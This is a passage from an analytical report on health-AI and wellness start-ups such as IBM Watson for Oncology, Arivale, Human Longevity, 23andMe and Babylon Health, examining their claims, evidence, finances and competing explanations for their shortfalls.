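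Norden's remarks on evidence are more damaging than the bleeding case. IBM's main evidence of quality was a set of concordance studies, which gave very different results in different countries. Norden told managers that the studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He advised against a rigorous study while IBM was selling the product, because the result "could be embarrassing at best". In public, however, he dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson. STAT's 2017 article quotes him arguing that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The comparison is weak because a parachute's benefit is obvious from a single jump, and his own slides show that he did not think Watson's benefit was obvious.

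IBM called STAT's 2018 report "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). The company said it had released 11 updates in the past year, some adding national guidelines, and that Watson now covered 13 cancers. Its oncology and genomics products were in use at 230 hospitals and had "supported care for more than 84,000 patients", almost double the number at the end of 2017.

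The complaint about timeliness has some merit, because the slides were a year old and the new guidelines addressed one of Norden's main criticisms. The other numbers are not evidence against his criticism. They combine two product lines, so they cannot be compared directly with the 50-odd hospitals that STAT had counted for Watson for Oncology alone. They also measure only use, so a hospital that bought Watson for marketing and ignored its advice would still count among the 230. IBM did not say how often the updated software agreed with the guidelines, which would have been the obvious rebuttal.

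Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), written for hospital managers, suggested that hospitals should make vendors prove their products on the hospital's own data before committing. A few weeks of such testing at Jupiter would probably have revealed the problems that its doctor later complained about to IBM.

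### Buying the data and selling it again

IBM bought companies that held health data while it was starting to sell Watson for Oncology. It paid about $1 billion for Merge Healthcare, which manages medical images, and $2.6 billion in 2016 for Truven Health Analytics, which gave IBM access to 100 million patient records. It also bought Phytel and Explorys, which worked with large sets of patient data. Merge and Truven together cost about $3.6 billion, several times any published total for iCarbonX. By 2017 Watson Health employed 7,000 people, and IBM valued the healthcare market for its products at $200 billion.

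IBM's reasoning resembled Wang Jun's. As MIT Technology Review explained, such software learns from examples with known answers, which are scarce in medicine. An ordinary person can label a tree for a self-driving car, but labelling a tissue slide takes an expert with years of training. Records that combine a patient's genes, treatment and results were even rarer. IBM hoped to overcome the shortage by buying data.

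The purchases seem unlikely to have improved Watson for Oncology as IBM had designed it, because it ranked treatments by what a few doctors preferred and did not need 100 million records to do so. Norden said the long-term goal was to combine data from trials and real patients until Watson could find the best treatments on its own. For that, IBM would have had to replace the core of the product, and the records would have had to include details such as the stage of each tumour and how it responded. Truven's best-known database, MarketScan, consists largely of insurance claims, which record what insurers paid for and usually leave out such details.

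On 21 January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The sale closed on 30 June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Francisco Partners completes acquisition of IBM Watson Health's data, assets*, and the business became a separate company called Merative, based in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Neither side disclosed the price, so the size of any loss to IBM is not public.

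Francisco Partners sorted Merative's products into six families, and Watson for Oncology was not among them. IBM had bought many of the listed products. MrWeb, a news service for market researchers, traced MarketScan and the drug reference Micromedex to Truven, and the Phytel and Merge products still carried those companies' names.

These older businesses survive in 2026. Merative sells Micromedex to hospital pharmacists, and in the exhibitor list of EAHP, their European association, it advertises an award for Micromedex as the best point-of-care drug reference of 2026. It emphasizes "expert curation" there, though Micromedex now also has an AI-powered search. Merative still sells Merge's imaging software too, with automatic measurements of heart ultrasound scans supplied by a partner, Us2.ai. These tools are useful for looking things up and handling images, but none of them chooses a cancer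 treatment for a patient.

### Claims and results

IBM kept some of its promises about how widely it would offer Watson, though usually late. Its least accurate claims were about how the software worked.

| When | Who made the claim | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering | Advice based on outcomes and evidence | Doctors' preferences set the ranking, and patients' outcomes played no part |
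| March 2012 | IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering | Pilots in late 2012, wider distribution in late 2013 | Two American medical groups were about to start testing in early 2013; by September 2017 two US hospitals had adopted the product, and most of its business was in Asia |
| Early 2013 | IBM, WellPoint and Memorial Sloan Kettering | Power to sift 1.5 million patient records | In July 2017 the training set held between 106 and 635 cases per cancer, and Norden's slides describe them as invented |
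| November 2013 | MD Anderson, in *The future of cancer treatment and research* | Its doctors would "soon" use the Advisor, and eventually all its clinics might | The Advisor never got beyond internal pilots |
| 2017 | An IBM sales representative | Watson could find "even new approaches" to cancer care | STAT found that the system created no new knowledge |
| June 2017 | DiSanzo | Doctors would "revolt" if she took Watson away | In the same month Norden was showing managers complaints from customers |
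| September 2017 | IBM | Advice on 12 cancers by the end of the year | IBM reported 13 by July 2018 |
| April 2018 | Kelly | Watson for Oncology was "going fabulously" | The product was missing from Merative's range four years later |

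## Arivale, Human Longevity, 23andMe and Babylon Health

IBM sold its cancer software to hospitals, whereas Arivale, Human Longevity, 23andMe and Babylon Health, which were also well funded, sold mainly to patients and healthy customers. All four delivered a working product, which iCarbonX never did with its digital copy, so their records are better evidence of whether people wanted the service and what it did for them.

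| Company | Promise | Money | Evidence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arivale | Catch the slide from health to disease and reverse it | Over $50 million raised | A study of 2,531 members with no comparison group | Closed in April 2019 |
| Human Longevity | Prevent the diseases of ageing with a vast genome database | Over $300 million raised by 2018 | Early disease in some seemingly healthy customers | Sells a $599 genome |
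| 23andMe | Reveal inherited disease risks from a saliva sample | $6 billion peak value | Accurate readings of known gene variants | Bankrupt in 2025; a nonprofit owns the data |
| Babylon Health | Free health advice as good as a top doctor's | $610 million in its two largest rounds | A role-play test on 100 invented cases | Insolvent in 2023 |

### Arivale

Leroy Hood, who championed P4 medicine, tested the approach on 108 volunteers before he built a company on it. Over nine months, his Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle sequenced their genomes, tested their blood and gut bacteria, and coached them by phone. In *Integrating big data and actionable health coaching to optimize wellness*, Hood, Lovejoy and Price (2015) expected such data to yield "predictive models of wellness and disease" and wanted to extend the project to 100,000 healthy people. They were replying to a critic who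 thought the project would lead to harmful over-testing.

The pilot had one clear success. Two volunteers carried gene variants that put them at severe risk of haemochromatosis, a dangerous build-up of iron. According to *Optimal nutrition and the ever-changing dietary landscape*, a conference report, both already had high iron without knowing it. By the end of the study, both had it under control. An ordinary iron test would also have detected the high iron, though people who feel well seldom ask for one.

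Hood launched Arivale in 2015 with Clayton Lewis as chief executive. In *Lessons Learned as President of the Institute for Systems Biology (2000–2018)*, Hood wrote that the aim was to find bodily signs that a chronic disease was starting and reverse the disease before it showed. He told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Arivale "really stands a chance of being the Google or Microsoft" of a new industry.

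Members got a genome sequence, blood tests about every six months and a monthly call with a dietitian or nurse. *Baseline Gut Metagenomic Functional Gene Signature Associated with Variable Weight Loss Responses* describes how the coaches drew their advice from standard sources, such as American Heart Association guidelines. Genes only adjusted the emphasis. For example, a coach might tell anyone with high blood pressure to eat less salt, and press the point harder if the member's genes suggested sensitivity to it. Members paid for tests and coaching, not for Hood's forecasts of disease, which researchers might one day extract from members' data.

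Lewis told GeekWire (2019) that about 20% of Arivale customers with signs of prediabetes or heart disease returned to the normal range within six months. He had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have done so without Arivale.

Some clients would certainly have improved without coaching, because an unusually high reading tends to fall by the next test, as Wang Jun's uric acid may have done. This effect is called regression to the mean. Suppose a woman's fasting blood sugar averages 98 mg/dL, and the normal range ends at 99. One morning she measures 103, and Arivale counts her as high. At the next test she will probably be back in the normal range whatever her coach tells her.

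Zubair, Conomos and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic Predisposition Impacts Clinical Changes in a Lifestyle Coaching Program*, followed 55 health measures in 2,531 Arivale members. Over six months, average fasting blood sugar fell by 5.7 mg/dL among the 317 members who started high and rose by 0.9 among the 1,673 who started in the normal range. Across all of them it moved by 0.1, which is no detectable change. Anyone who looked only at the members who started high would have seen an impressive improvement that the membership as a whole did not have. Zubair and colleagues, who included Hood and two Arivale executives, pointed out this problem themselves.

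Other results held up better. HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months, fell by 0.20 percentage points in a year across the whole group, and it also fell among members who started in the normal range. Members lost about four pounds in six months and had kept most of it off after a year. Regression to the mean among members who started high cannot explain the HbA1c fall in those who started in the normal range, though it could still play a part if people tended to join when their health was at a low point.

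The share of members with HbA1c outside the normal range fell from 27.6% to 22.6%. That drop of nearly a fifth is close to Lewis's figure and may be its source. But the share with fasting blood sugar outside the normal range rose from 15.9% to 17.2%.

Self-selection is a harder problem. People who pay thousands of dollars for a wellness programme have usually decided to change their habits, and some would have lost the weight with free diet advice. The analysis also left out anyone without a follow-up test at least 90 days after the first, and members who gave up early probably did worse than those who stayed. Zubair and colleagues compared their HbA1c result favourably with that of the Diabetes Prevention Program, a randomised trial of lifestyle coaching in which HbA1c fell by slightly under 0.1 points after a year. But that trial had a comparison group, so its researchers could subtract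 the change that would have happened without coaching, which Arivale could not do.

Even if the programme worked, the study cannot show that the genome or gut bacteria data contributed anything, because every member got both the data and the coaching. Zubair and colleagues suggested a comparison with ordinary coaching. According to MedCity News' *Personalized health coaching startup Arivale shuts down*, Arivale ended up selling both versions, with coaching alone at $99 a month and coaching with the data at $199. (GeekWire reported that most members paid $99 a month for the main programme.) Randomly assigning a few hundred new members to one or the other would have tested the company's central idea.

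Arivale closed because testing members and finding new ones cost too much. It first charged $3,500 a year, then cut the price to $99 a month, or $1,188 a year, but the tests did not get cheaper as quickly as it had expected. Lewis called the approach "wickedly expensive". Arivale also ran a trial inside a clinic with Spectrum Health, a Michigan hospital group, where Lewis said anyone who walked in met what was basically an Arivale commercial. About 10% signed up. Over its lifetime the company raised more than $50 million and served about 5,000 people, or roughly $10,000 of investment per member.

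On 24 April 2019 Arivale laid off its staff of about 120 and closed the programme. In a letter that GeekWire printed, it told customers that the programme cost more to run than they could pay. In interviews, Lewis doubted that there was a meaningful American market for any programme whose benefits lie in the future, though he also thought that Arivale had been "probably a decade too early". A former employee blamed management, saying it had spent too much on events and parties and hired more coaches than it could keep busy.

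Researchers have used Arivale's data since the company closed. *Manifestations of Alzheimer's disease genetic risk in the blood are evident* uses the genomes and blood tests of 2,831 members to examine how inherited risk of Alzheimer's disease appears in the blood of healthy adults. This could help with Hood's original aim, but linking a blood pattern to a known genetic risk is still some way short of forecasting who will fall ill.

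### Human Longevity

Craig Venter, who had led one of the first efforts to map the human genome, launched Human Longevity in March 2014 with two co-founders and $70 million. The company planned to read up to 40,000 genomes a year, and later 100,000, and combine them with medical records and data on gut bacteria and blood chemistry in the largest database of its kind (Human Longevity, 2014). Venter said it would "change the way medicine is practiced" by making it preventive and cheaper. The company expected to earn money by licensing the database to drug companies, and it also planned to develop stem cell treatments.

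Venter raised more than $300 million for Human Longevity, according to Fierce Biotech's *Venter to leave Human Longevity as turnover at the top continues*. A 2017 funding round valued the company at more than $1.6 billion. By the end of 2018 it was trying to raise $25 million at a valuation of $310 million, about 80% lower, and half its 300 employees had gone. MedCity News' *Former unicorn genetics startup Human Longevity loses its horn* (2018) also describes chaos in the company's leadership. Venter stepped down as chief executive in 2017, came back, and left again in May 2018. The company then sued him, alleging he had stolen trade secrets.

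Human Longevity was left with the Health Nucleus, a check-up in San Diego that cost between $4,950 and $25,000 and included a full genome sequence, a whole-body MRI scan, heart monitoring and tests of memory and thinking. The company said it had found early disease in people who seemed healthy. That is plausible, since a whole-body scan will find some tumours, but this is detection rather than prediction, and the scan would have found the same tumours without the genome sequence. Critics also complained that the company's claims lacked peer-reviewed validation. GeekWire attributed the lower valuation to investors losing faith in the company's ability to sell to either wealthy individuals or drug companies.

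The company survived under Wei-Wu He, an investor who took control in 2019 and has put in about $70 million of his own money. In August 2026 it began selling genome sequencing to the public for $599. Three months earlier it had spun out an AI company, Human Life Foundation Models, to build what He calls "a continuously improving digital representation of someone's biology". International Business Times' *Human Longevity's Second Act* (2026), a friendly article by an outside contributor, says this model will combine genomes, scans, blood tests and wearables to predict a person's risks. Wang Jun promised much the same at TED in 2017. Human Longevity is better placed to test the idea than iCarbonX was, because it has years of data on its customers and could check what a model would have forecast for them against the illnesses they later developed.

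In October 2026 Human Longevity (2026) extended its pledge of up to $1 million towards cancer treatment to cover breast cancer. The company uses the pledge to advertise its confidence, but it resembles insurance more than evidence. If few customers develop the cancer during the covered period, the company can afford the pledge whether or not its screening works.

### 23andMe

23andMe, which Anne Wojcicki co-founded in 2006, had the simplest product of the four. Customers posted a saliva sample and received a report on their ancestry and, in the health version, their inherited risks of conditions such as Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's. The US Food and Drug Administration made the company stop selling its health reports in 2013 because it had not shown that they were valid, then authorised a first group of disease-risk reports in 2017. Unlike Arivale's coaching, 23andMe's reports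 therefore faced an outside check. It covered whether the test read the gene variants correctly and whether research linked them to disease, but a correct report of a slightly raised risk may still be of little use to the customer.

Lewis, whose own company had just closed, told GeekWire that 23andMe had succeeded because it charged a low, one-time price for a simple product, which he dismissed as "genetic entertainment". The one-time price also became a weakness, because a person's DNA hardly changes and a satisfied customer has no reason to buy a second kit.

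23andMe went public in 2021 by merging with a shell company set up by the billionaire Richard Branson, and its value briefly reached $6 billion. It had not made a profit since the listing when *After its entire board resigned overnight, 23andMe will cut over 200 employees* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported that demand for its kits was slowing. By September 2024, when every director except Wojcicki resigned, the company was worth about $150 million. Two months later it cut 40% of its staff and dropped its drug research, including work on cancer. A data breach in 2023 had also exposed information on nearly seven million people, about half of its customers.

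23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that Wojcicki created, bought the samples and genetic data. In July 2026, a judge approved a $46.75 million payout to customers affected by the 2023 data breach (Yildirim (2026), *Court Approves $46 Million 23andMe Settlement For 2023 Data Breach Victims*). That October, the former parent company, now called Chrome Holding Co., agreed to pay California $6 million, subject to court approval (Smalley (2026), *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*).

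23andMe ran out of new customers and mishandled the data of its existing ones. Either could have happened to a company with excellent predictions, so these problems are weak evidence about whether its disease-risk reports were right.

### Babylon Health

Babylon, which Ali Parsa founded in London in 2013, offered video appointments with doctors and a chatbot that asked about symptoms, listed possible causes and advised users how quickly to seek help. In the terms used for the other products, the chatbot performed detection, with triage (deciding how urgent a case is) added. Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023) puts Babylon's two largest private funding rounds at $60 million in 2017 and $550 million in 2019, a European record for digital health.

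Doctors supplied most of the knowledge in Babylon's chatbot. They mapped the links between diseases, symptoms and risk factors, and estimated how likely each symptom was in each disease. Base rates came from population statistics where available. The software used a user's answers to calculate the most likely causes and choose the question that would narrow them down most. It then recommended the option, from self-care to an ambulance, with the least expected harm, applying a penalty for excessive caution. Hugh Harvey, who worked on regulation at Babylon in 2016 and 2017, told Sifted that when he arrived the chatbot still ran on an Excel spreadsheet that junior doctors had filled in.

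On 27 June 2018, at the Royal College of Physicians in London, Parsa announced that Babylon's chatbot had scored 81% on questions from the exam that British doctors take to become general practitioners (GPs). He said the technology could give anyone health advice "on par with top-rated practicing clinicians", according to MobiHealthNews' *Babylon's AI passes mockup of UK's GP exam, goes head-to-head with doctors*.

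News reports compared the 81% with an average of 72% for human doctors. But the company's own paper, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), gives 72% as the average pass mark, not the average doctor's score. The chatbot had scored above the pass mark on the diagnostic questions only, and Razzaki and colleagues wrote that the result did not show that it could pass the whole exam.

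The sample was also small. The team used 15 practice questions for one part of the exam and 36 for another, and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the chatbot's top three suggestions. The chatbot got 13 of the 15 (87%) and 27 of the 36 (75%). The unweighted average is 81%, but pooling the questions gives 40 out of 51, or 78%, with a margin of error from about 65% to 87%, so even the claim that it beat the pass mark is uncertain.

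In the same paper's larger and more informative test, GPs acted out 100 invented cases for the chatbot and for seven other GPs, each of whom saw between 47 and 78 of them. The chatbot's list of possible conditions included the right one in 80.0% of cases, against 83.9% for the average doctor. An independent judge rated the chatbot's triage advice safe in 97.0% of cases, against 93.1% for the doctors. The judge found the chatbot's lists comparable in quality to the doctors', but one of Babylon's own GPs rated only 52% of the chatbot's lists acceptable, compared with at least 76% for each doctor.

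In *Paper Review* (2018), Enrico Coiera, who studies health software at Macquarie University in Sydney, objected that Babylon's paper had excluded cases outside the chatbot's range, while the doctors could not skip the ones they were bad at. He found no statistical testing. He also noticed that one of the seven doctors did far worse than the rest, and that without this doctor the others beat the chatbot on every measure of diagnosis. Dropping the weakest doctor after seeing the results is unfair to the chatbot, and on one measure the doctors' resulting lead is only 0.3 points. But because removing one doctor changes the winner, the comparison cannot support a claim in either direction.

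Coiera was wrong to describe the test as roughly equivalent to scoring a model on its own training data. Saurabh Johri, Babylon's chief scientist, replied in MobiHealthNews that the cases were new to the model, which matches the paper. However, the cases all involved conditions the chatbot covered, and a real patient could have one it did not. The chatbot did not cover skin conditions, pregnancy or children's illnesses.

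The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, called the claims "dubious". That November, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) concluded in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, that the study gave no convincing evidence that the chatbot could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the chatbot might do significantly worse. Johri replied in Management in Practice that Babylon had never intended to claim superiority "in natural settings". He and Babylon's paper were both cautious, but Parsa's announcement was not, and it reached far more people.

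**Use without trials.** Razzaki and colleagues tested a version of Babylon's chatbot that had not been released in June 2018, so their results did not describe the one patients were using. Babylon had launched GP at Hand, a practice within Britain's National Health Service (NHS), in November 2017. By December 2019, when Undark published *Medical Advice From a Bot*, people had used the symptom checker more than 1.7 million times, but there was still no peer-reviewed randomised trial of it. Babylon's clinical innovation director said the company had tested its safety, but not "in the form of clinical trials yet".

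An NHS doctor testing the chatbot on his own entered the case of a 59-year-old female smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea, and it suggested a panic attack or depression. When he changed the patient's sex to male, it raised possible heart problems and recommended an emergency department or an ambulance. Heart attacks are more common in men of that age, so some difference in the ranking is defensible. But the software was supposed to weigh the harm of missing a disease as well as its likelihood, and missing a heart attack can be fatal. Examples like this cannot give an error rate, which would have required a study of real patients.

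Babylon's business depended on its technology reducing the time patients spent with doctors, but according to Sifted, the savings never came. The NHS paid Babylon's practice, GP at Hand, a flat fee per patient, and in 2022 Parsa admitted that the company lost money on every patient in Britain, even though the practice's patients were mostly younger and healthier than average, and so easier to treat (Powell, 2026, *Can the NHS crisis be solved by partnering with tech start-ups?*). A contract in Wolverhampton, a city of 300,000 people, ended eight years early with 5,000 patients registered.

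Expanding abroad added to Babylon's problems. In South East Asia a headache and fever can mean dengue, so the company had to hire local doctors to enter new data. In Missouri, many of its patients on public insurance had no smartphone that could run the app.

Babylon listed in New York in October 2021, valued at $4.2 billion, but investors withdrew just before the listing and left it $300 million short. In 2022 it lost $221 million on revenue of about $1 billion, most of which came from American contracts to provide care. Its US business entered liquidation in August 2023, and Fierce Healthcare's *Once a 'unicorn,' Babylon Health sells UK business to eMed* reports that shareholders got nothing from the sale of the UK business. By October 2023, Babylon had raised less than $7 million from the parts it had managed to sell.

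## Four explanations for the shortfall

Founders, customers, doctors and researchers have offered four main explanations for why these companies delivered so much less than they announced. Some blame the models, which did not work well outside the places where they were developed. Others think nobody could have forecast individual illness from such data, or that a correct forecast would have done little good. The founders mostly blame cost, timing, customers and governments. A group of academics blames a market in which companies could raise money and sell products before any outsider had tested them.

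### The models did not transfer

STAT's reporters, in Scientific American, called Watson for Oncology "Memorial Sloan Kettering in a portable box". Leif Jensen, who directs the centre that includes the cancer department at Copenhagen's Rigshospitalet, similarly said the system put "too much stress on American studies". Martijn van Oijen, a Dutch epidemiologist who strongly believes in AI for cancer care, objected that Memorial Sloan Kettering had "a different approach than some other hospitals in the world".

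A model learns patterns from the place that supplied its examples. Some are biological and hold nearly everywhere, while others are local habits that differ between hospitals. STAT's reporters found several such differences. Doctors in Taiwan use American guidelines but often give lower doses to limit side effects. A Thai hospital followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, added that a hospital with mostly affluent patients would teach the software "race, gender, and class bias".

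IBM offered to fix this by adapting the software to each hospital. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at the Thai hospital, said his doctors saw little point in that, because Watson would then repeat the advice they had just given it. This problem is specific to software that copies doctors' preferences. A model trained on patients' outcomes could be adjusted to a new hospital and still give its doctors information they didn't have.

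Medical records also differ from place to place. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, said, "Teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought", because doctors use their own acronyms and shorthand and make mistakes. BigDATAwire (2021) quotes three Harvard and MIT researchers who found that the algorithms prominent in research papers are "not, for the most part, executable at the frontlines of clinical practice", partly because they fit badly with how healthcare already works. This is a somewhat different problem, because a model can stay accurate in a new hospital and still fail if nobody has time to enter its data. Researchers are still studying where AI improves care outside controlled settings, and Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) describes a review of that question by doctors and scientists at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions.

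This explanation applies only to companies whose models performed well where they were developed. It cannot account for iCarbonX, which has published no accuracy figures for any location, or for Arivale, whose coaches mostly followed standard guidelines.

### The goal was out of reach or of little use

Paula Ladd, who founded the genetic testing start-up SNPgenomics at about the same time as Arivale, told GeekWire that the science was not advanced enough to support broad wellness advice. She said of genes' role in wellness, "As a researcher, I don't understand it well enough."

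On the pessimistic view, whether a healthy person falls ill within ten years depends partly on future infections, injuries, habits and chance, which no test taken today can measure. Collecting more data about the person's present state therefore helps less and less. Discovering new warning signs is also harder than recognizing known ones. MIT Technology Review called this Watson's chicken-and-egg problem, because experts can't sort training examples of a link between genes and disease that nobody has found yet.

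A correct forecast may also change nothing, either because no treatment exists or because the advice is what everyone already hears. In proto.life's review of *The Age of Scientific Wellness*, a book by Leroy Hood and his colleague Nathan Price, the reviewer describes joining Arivale after it cut its price and says they "didn't learn anything I didn't already know". Most of the customers the reviewer knew were already aware of the biggest changes they needed to make, such as losing weight. According to MedCity News, clinicians also doubted the field's value and scientific validity.

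Poor accuracy or poor usefulness alone would be enough to keep these ventures from delivering what they promised. A test could predict an untreatable brain disease perfectly without prolonging anyone's life, but a crude score for heart disease can do a lot of good because drugs for high blood pressure are cheap and work well.

Hood and Price think the record already refutes the pessimists. When an Arivale member fell ill, Hood and Price could find markers in that person's stored measurements that had changed, in some cases a year or more before any symptoms. They also describe a seemingly healthy woman with stubbornly high cholesterol. Arivale's tests detected early autoimmune thyroid disease, and her cholesterol returned to normal after she changed her diet and took supplements.

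The thyroid case is plausible, but it is an example of detection rather than prediction. Finding early signs of an illness after someone has become ill is also much easier than forecasting it. With hundreds of measurements on each person, some will drift by chance before any illness, so a useful marker must also stay steady in the thousands of members who remained well.

### The idea was sound but the circumstances were wrong

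One explanation is that these ventures came too early. Its best-known version is Clayton Lewis's remark that Arivale was "probably a decade too early." The company also said in its closing letter, which GeekWire printed, that it was "simply too early" to sell such a service directly to consumers. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist who advised Arivale and was an early member, expected the cost of tests and coaching to fall and Arivale's model to return. Hood agreed that the tests cost too much, though earlier that month he had called the programme, at over a thousand dollars a year, "a real bargain" for anyone it made healthy.

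Lewis made two claims that lead to different forecasts. If the tests were too expensive, as he said, cheaper ones should revive the business. But cheaper tests would not help much if, as he also said, Americans live too much in the moment to pay for future health. He blamed himself too, saying "I drank my own Kool-Aid". He had come to think that Arivale should have launched cheaper and simpler programmes instead of spending its first years trying to prove that its main one worked. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that companies sold too soon. However, Arivale's main study had no comparison group, so those years produced little evidence that the programme worked.

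IBM's explanation changed. Arvind Krishna, who became chief executive in April 2020, said in TIME's *IBM Was Once King of AI* (2022) that the market "wasn't quite ready" in the early 2010s to trust AI in critical fields. He wished IBM had started where a slightly wrong answer does little harm, such as recommending books. In a 2026 podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, he put more of the blame on IBM. He said it should have built components instead of one large application, and that it had chosen perhaps the hardest field, "an industry you know nothing about". He also said nobody at IBM was used to selling to doctors or dealing with the US drug regulator. These mistakes don't concern the quality of Watson's advice, and Krishna still thought IBM might have succeeded.

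Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager who has written several books about the company, thought IBM had spent too little on Watson. He told STAT that IBM put about 11.5 times its annual earnings into developing its mainframe computer in the 1960s, equivalent to $137 billion for Watson. By that standard, none of the companies in this history had enough money. But the argument holds only if more money would have produced a working product, which is the point in dispute.

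Governments are the other obstacle. Wang Jun told Health Tech World that "Political concerns are also a major issue" for iCarbonX, alongside manufacturing and winning trust in its technology. ChinaBio Today's *US Government Forces US Healthcare Company to Divest Investment From China's iCarbonX* (2019) describes the PatientsLikeMe case as the first report of the US government forcing an American healthcare company to drop a Chinese investor. Hood and Price complain about regulation. Arivale's scientists found a marker that seemed to predict pancreatic cancer in one participant, but federal rules barred them from disclosing it without clinical trials and regulatory approval. Their frustration is understandable, but one case is not enough to show that a marker predicts cancer, and an unproven warning could lead to needless and risky procedures.

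Many people still believe the idea only needs better circumstances. In November 2026, *AI Chief* quoted Bilal Muhsin, an executive at the medical technology company BD, as saying that without continuous, real-time data on patients "we will all fail" (Kayser, 2026). He may be right about some hospital uses, but in 2016 Wang also thought that data was the only thing still missing.

### The companies sold claims before anyone had tested them

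The main academics who hold this view are John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and his co-authors Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan. In 2019 they examined 18 current and 29 former healthcare "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. According to MedTech Dive, 10 of the current and 12 of the former unicorns had no highly cited medical papers. The researchers warned against "stealth research". *Voice is the New Blood* (2025), a study of start-ups that diagnose illness from speech, traces the term to a 2015 article about Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing start-up, and similar companies. In a passage quoted by Healthcare Dive, the three researchers wrote that showing data to investors or regulators in private "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community". According to The Stanford Daily, they also argued that secretive companies may offer as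 much potential for fraud and hype as for real innovation.

Even without fraud, an investor who sees only a company's own demonstrations cannot distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one, so money tends to go to whoever promises most. A company with a good product then gains little by testing it. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean venture capitalist and author of a book on AI in healthcare, told STAT that IBM had run no clinical trial of Watson for Oncology because it was "too risky." No regulator in South Korea or the United States required a trial, and hospitals were already using the product, so a good result would have added few sales, while a poor one would have hurt the whole company.

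Vague language made the problem worse. IBM marketed Watson as "cognitive computing". Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, argues that as a result "business people took Watson too seriously" while technical people dismissed it.

Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, denied that IBM had overhyped Watson, though Fortune (2019) noted that nearly everyone else believed it had. Ioannidis himself told MedCity News that companies can have legitimate reasons for publishing less than their valuations might suggest. His team's measure is also crude, because citations measure how much attention a paper gets. A company can publish excellent chemistry, as HealthTell's founders did, without ever testing a forecast.

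An untested product may still work. Missing tests can explain how the gap between promise and result grew so wide and why buyers took so long to notice it, but not why a product was poor. Complaints about missing tests continue in the National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (2026), where the medical AI researcher H. Estiri writes that "deployment is not validation, adoption is not evidence" and urges hospitals to build the capacity to check vendors' claims on their own patients.

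### How to tell the explanations apart

The table separates the two halves of the pessimistic case, because different studies test them.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models did not transfer | A model does well at home and clearly worse elsewhere, and local adjustment recovers some of the loss | Accuracy holds up elsewhere, or was already poor at home |
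| Illness is too hard to forecast | Accuracy stays modest even at home, and new kinds of data add little to age, family history and routine tests | New data clearly beats simple formulas on people the model has not seen |
| Forecasts do not help | People who get a correct warning end up no healthier than similar people who do not | Randomised trials in which warnings improve health |
| Cost, timing, customers or governments | Solvent firms that no government blocks succeed, as do successors with cheaper tests | Such firms still cannot show good forecasts or healthier customers |
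| Claims sold before testing | Money goes to companies regardless of evidence, and outside tests fall short of the claims | Investors favour better-tested firms, or outside tests confirm the claims |

Some early evidence bears on the last row. *Voice is the New Blood* cites research finding that publishing does not affect a start-up's valuation. *Top-funded digital health companies offering lifestyle interventions for dementia prevention* (2025) found no direct link between funding and relevant publications. Constant Therapy Health, with €29.3 million in funding, and Beynex, with €0.1 million, each had two qualifying publications, and seven of the ten companies had none. Ten companies are too few to settle much. *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups* (2022) reports that US digital health start-ups had raised over $77 billion since 2011 but that their effect on health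 was hard to measure, which makes a broader check difficult.

A company that sells a product before testing it can also have one or more of the other problems. Watson for Oncology applied one hospital's practices in other countries, and IBM avoided an independent study that might have exposed the problem.

Other pairs of explanations conflict. A solvent company should get into trouble as it grows if its model does not transfer, because expansion puts bad advice in more hospitals, but it should do better if cost was the real obstacle. Poor transfer and hopeless forecasting cannot both be true of one model, since a model that never worked where it was developed has no accuracy to lose. They can both be true of a company that sold several products.

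People who say "too early" and people who say "impossible" agree about what happened in the 2010s but disagree about what comes next. Lewis's version of "too early" is useful because he put a number on it, ten years. Ten years after Arivale's launch was 2025, the year Wang said his company could run its blood tests for a few dollars. If cheap tests still produce no good forecasts, it will be hard to blame cost. The "too early" explanation can be tested only if it specifies which cost has to fall, and how far.

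Weak sales are the most ambiguous evidence, because useless services and useful but overpriced ones both sell badly. Ladd told GeekWire that she never came home from work wishing she had tested her microbiome, "but I do wonder whether I have influenza or not". A flu test can change what she does that evening. Renewals at the lower price would be more informative than first sales, because those customers had tried the service. Krishna's explanation that the market was not ready is similarly ambiguous. The Copenhagen hospital tried Watson, found that its doctors agreed with the software in only about a third of cases, and decided not to buy it. That disagreement does not prove the advice was bad, but the hospital did not reject Watson simply because it was unready to trust AI.

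## Whether the models kept their accuracy in new places

Testing the transfer explanation requires results for the same model from several places. Watson for Oncology is the only product from these companies that outsiders compared with doctors in a large number of hospitals, but those comparisons measured agreement with the doctors. Two tools from other firms provide better evidence about accuracy because researchers could check their results against an actual illness. One is a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to American hospitals, and the other is an eye-screening system from Google.

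### Why accuracy falls when a model moves

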